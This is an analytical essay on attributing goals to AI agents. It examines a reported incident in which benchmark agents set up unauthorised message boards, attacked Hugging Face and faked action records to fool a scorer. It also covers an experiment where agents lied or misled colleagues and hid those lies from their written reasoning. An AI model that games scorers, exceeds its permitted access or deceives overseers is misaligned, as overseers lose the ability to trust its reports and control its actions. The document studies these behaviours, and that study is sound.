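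These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Several of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing, because the flag appeared in their transcripts too early. One had a very large budget left but reasoned that its "own utility" might already be near zero. A small sacrifice is weak evidence of how much the agent valued what it got in return. Another agent, which thought it could still pass, removed its own experiment minutes before submitting, because the risk to its score seemed greater than the benefit.

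Wijk and colleagues often describe the agents as a "collective". One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents whose runs were ending passed their work on to others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Attributing the goal to the group explains why a project could outlast the agent that started it.

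A goal attributed to the group predicts what most of the agents will do over an afternoon, but not what a particular agent will do. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed away. Another vetoed a plan to ask a researcher by email for access to a dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. Some agents ignored requests to wait, which annoyed the agents that had made them.

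The press mostly wrote about models. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) attributes the breach to a single model, although the article says that a combination of models was responsible. If a model has a goal, signs of it should appear in other runs of the same model, and there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI describes one agent from that month, working on a task unrelated to cybersecurity, that couldn't reach a protein database it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

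But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark in July, and only about 1,200 are known to have used the main board. Those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The model tends to look for a workaround when it can't do a task as instructed. That description fits the evidence better than "the model wants to cheat", which would lead us to expect more cheating than is known to have happened.

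Blaming the models also leaves out what people did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to the same benchmark, and those on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. This matters for deciding who was responsible, but it doesn't show what the agents were trying to do.

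The remaining possible explanation is the training process, which could have produced agents that look for ways to cheat if it rewarded high scores without checking how agents got them. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether behaviour like this can be traced to particular training runs. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. One lead is OpenAI's statement that the research agents were trained while agents had an earlier unintended message board and internet access. Another is a researcher's observation that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

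This description takes the design stance. It could explain where the agents' habits came from and help OpenAI change them, even if nobody ever settles what the agents wanted. But it would be odd to say that the training process wanted to break into Hugging Face, because it had no beliefs about the scorer and didn't choose whether to join the attack. Individual agents had such beliefs and made that choice, so they are the best candidates for having had the goal. We still need the group to explain how the agents achieved so much, and the model and its training to explain why so many of them behaved alike.

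### Does a mental label predict anything?

Words like "wanted", "believed" and "cheated" are controversial in AI safety research. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) summarises an objection made by Summerfield and colleagues (2025) and Gupta and colleagues (2026). They object that researchers label a behaviour with an everyday mental term and then treat the label as proof of the mental state.

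Taraz and colleagues reply with Dennett's argument. They say that attributing a goal to an agent after seeing the first half of a run lets an observer forecast the second half far better. They add that this is usually true in their own experiments, and they make no claim about whether the agents have the mental states that words like "goal" would describe in a person.

Their main experiment takes place in a simulated company, where four employees have their personal AI agents divide up some work. Two of them, Alice and Carol, have said in private messages that they don't want to work with a colleague, Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to. The agents aren't allowed to reveal what their employees have said in private, but other agents keep asking them for reasons. Unless the other gives way, neither Alice's agent nor Carol's can get its employee the task without Bob while also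 keeping her secret and being honest.

Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those, 41 made at least one false claim, for instance that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements, and the remaining 28 did neither.

These results give less support to the forecasting argument than they seem to, because an observer who guessed that every agent would try to avoid Bob would be right 96% of the time without watching any of the run. It is harder to forecast how an agent will try to avoid him, and knowing its goal is not enough to predict whether it will lie, mislead, reveal the secret or just refuse to explain. The main results show what the agents did, but not how well an observer could have predicted it.

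A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the agent has the goal. A colleague asked Alice's agent for a meeting at four o'clock, and Bob then proposed the same time. In eight of ten runs, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the colleague's request and used it as an excuse not to work with Bob. In a control condition, in which Alice had nothing against Bob, agents usually asked the colleague to move the meeting. The response to the same request depended on whether the agent had a reason to avoid Bob, much as infants' expectations about a jump depended on whether the barrier was in the way. This supports attributing the goal, but it can't exclude the device hypothesis, because a fixed rule about making excuses for people who dislike each other would produce the same result.

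The label "deceptive" predicts behavior less well. In the main experiment, every agent running on Kimi K3 made false claims or misled its colleagues, while 11 of the 20 running on GPT-5.6 Sol did neither. Someone who concluded that Kimi K3 was the more deceptive model would have expected it to use the excuse more often, but it did so in at most two runs out of ten. Part of the difference may come from the stricter confidentiality instructions in the second experiment. Even so, an observer could have predicted what GPT-5.6 Sol would do next better from "it wants to keep Alice away from Bob" than from "it is honest."

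The objection therefore seems right about some labels and wrong about others. In the Hugging Face case, it applies best to "altruistic", which describes what some agents did for others but doesn't yet explain why they did it. Wijk and colleagues use the word for agents that risked their own runs, and some of the agents used it themselves. But agents that had learned to collaborate in training, or that treated requests on the message board as instructions, could have behaved the same way. Wijk and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not have the scope to investigate them.

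"They want to find out how the scorer works" is easier to test, because it implies what the agents should look for and when they should lose interest. Still, it would not have led anyone to predict an attack on Hugging Face in particular. The search for a way in was a minor project until one agent made a breakthrough on 11 July. A much simpler rule, that agents do whatever most of the others on the board are doing, would have been a good predictor that they would join, and it doesn't involve the scorer.

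The transcripts would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could cut each one in half and ask some people to predict the second half from the agent's supposed goal, and others to predict it from a plain list of what the agent had done so far. If the first group did no better, the goal would add nothing to the prediction. Both groups would have to predict before seeing the second half, so that no one could adjust the goal to fit it.

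### What written reasoning adds

People who watched a circle in a maze could infer its goal only from its path, and infants also have only movement to judge from. Wijk and colleagues could also read what the agents wrote before they acted. This is how they discovered the agents' mistake about the scorer, which would have been very hard to infer from actions alone. Written reasoning can also show what an agent considered and rejected, such as the email to the researcher, which left no trace in what the agents did to Hugging Face.

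In July, Fortune wrote that the AI didn't know it was hacking and might not have considered its work cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may have been right, since the agents had little to gain from causing damage. But when Wijk and colleagues had a language model search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, it found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

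There is some reason to think that the agents did not write their reasoning for an audience. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but they discussed these plans openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to worry about who reads it. About 7% of the transcripts contain at least one action that the agent successfully faked. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they show that the record of an agent's actions isn't always more trustworthy than the record of its reasoning.

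An agent's reasoning may still mislead observers about its beliefs. Of the 41 agents that made false claims in Taraz and colleagues' experiment, 20 had written beforehand that the claim was false or that they couldn't verify it. Eighteen of these then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. One agent first reasoned that calling Carol a strong candidate for the task would contradict the evidence, but later decided that it wasn't a lie. An observer could reach opposite conclusions about whether this agent believed what it said, depending on which part of its reasoning they read.

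The other 21 agents never wrote that their claims were false, although each had read a message or calendar entry that contradicted them. They may have overlooked the contradiction, or noticed it without writing it down. The 66 agents that misled others with true statements don't help determine which, because Taraz and colleagues counted an agent as misleading only if its reasoning showed that the reason it gave wasn't the real one. They therefore grouped agents that misled people without acknowledging it with those that did nothing deceptive.

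Taraz and colleagues also tried adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf, with 100 agents in each condition. With the instruction, 30 agents made false claims, compared with 28 without it. But the number that did so without admitting it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. This increase is small and could be due to chance. If it is real, the instruction made agents less likely to admit their false claims in their reasoning but no less likely to make them, and someone who searched only the reasoning for signs of lying would have thought the instruction had worked.

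Outside researchers often can't read a model's raw reasoning. Taraz and colleagues had no access to it for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so their findings about how agents argue away doubts apply only to the open-weight models. Wijk and colleagues did see raw reasoning from OpenAI's models, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts. They had to paraphrase the rest, and in places they weren't sure what the original meant.

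The three investigators also couldn't read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search, classify and summarise them. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. For example, when one agent disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had also powered some of the attackers, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately, though they noticed no case of this.

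The estimate that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer depends on how one language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, interpreted what other models wrote. If it tends to accept agents' accounts of their motives, it will find the motives they talk about most. People could check this by classifying a random sample of the 100 transcripts without seeing the model's answers. They would need to read long stretches of each transcript, because an agent's reason for joining the attack may appear well before it joins.
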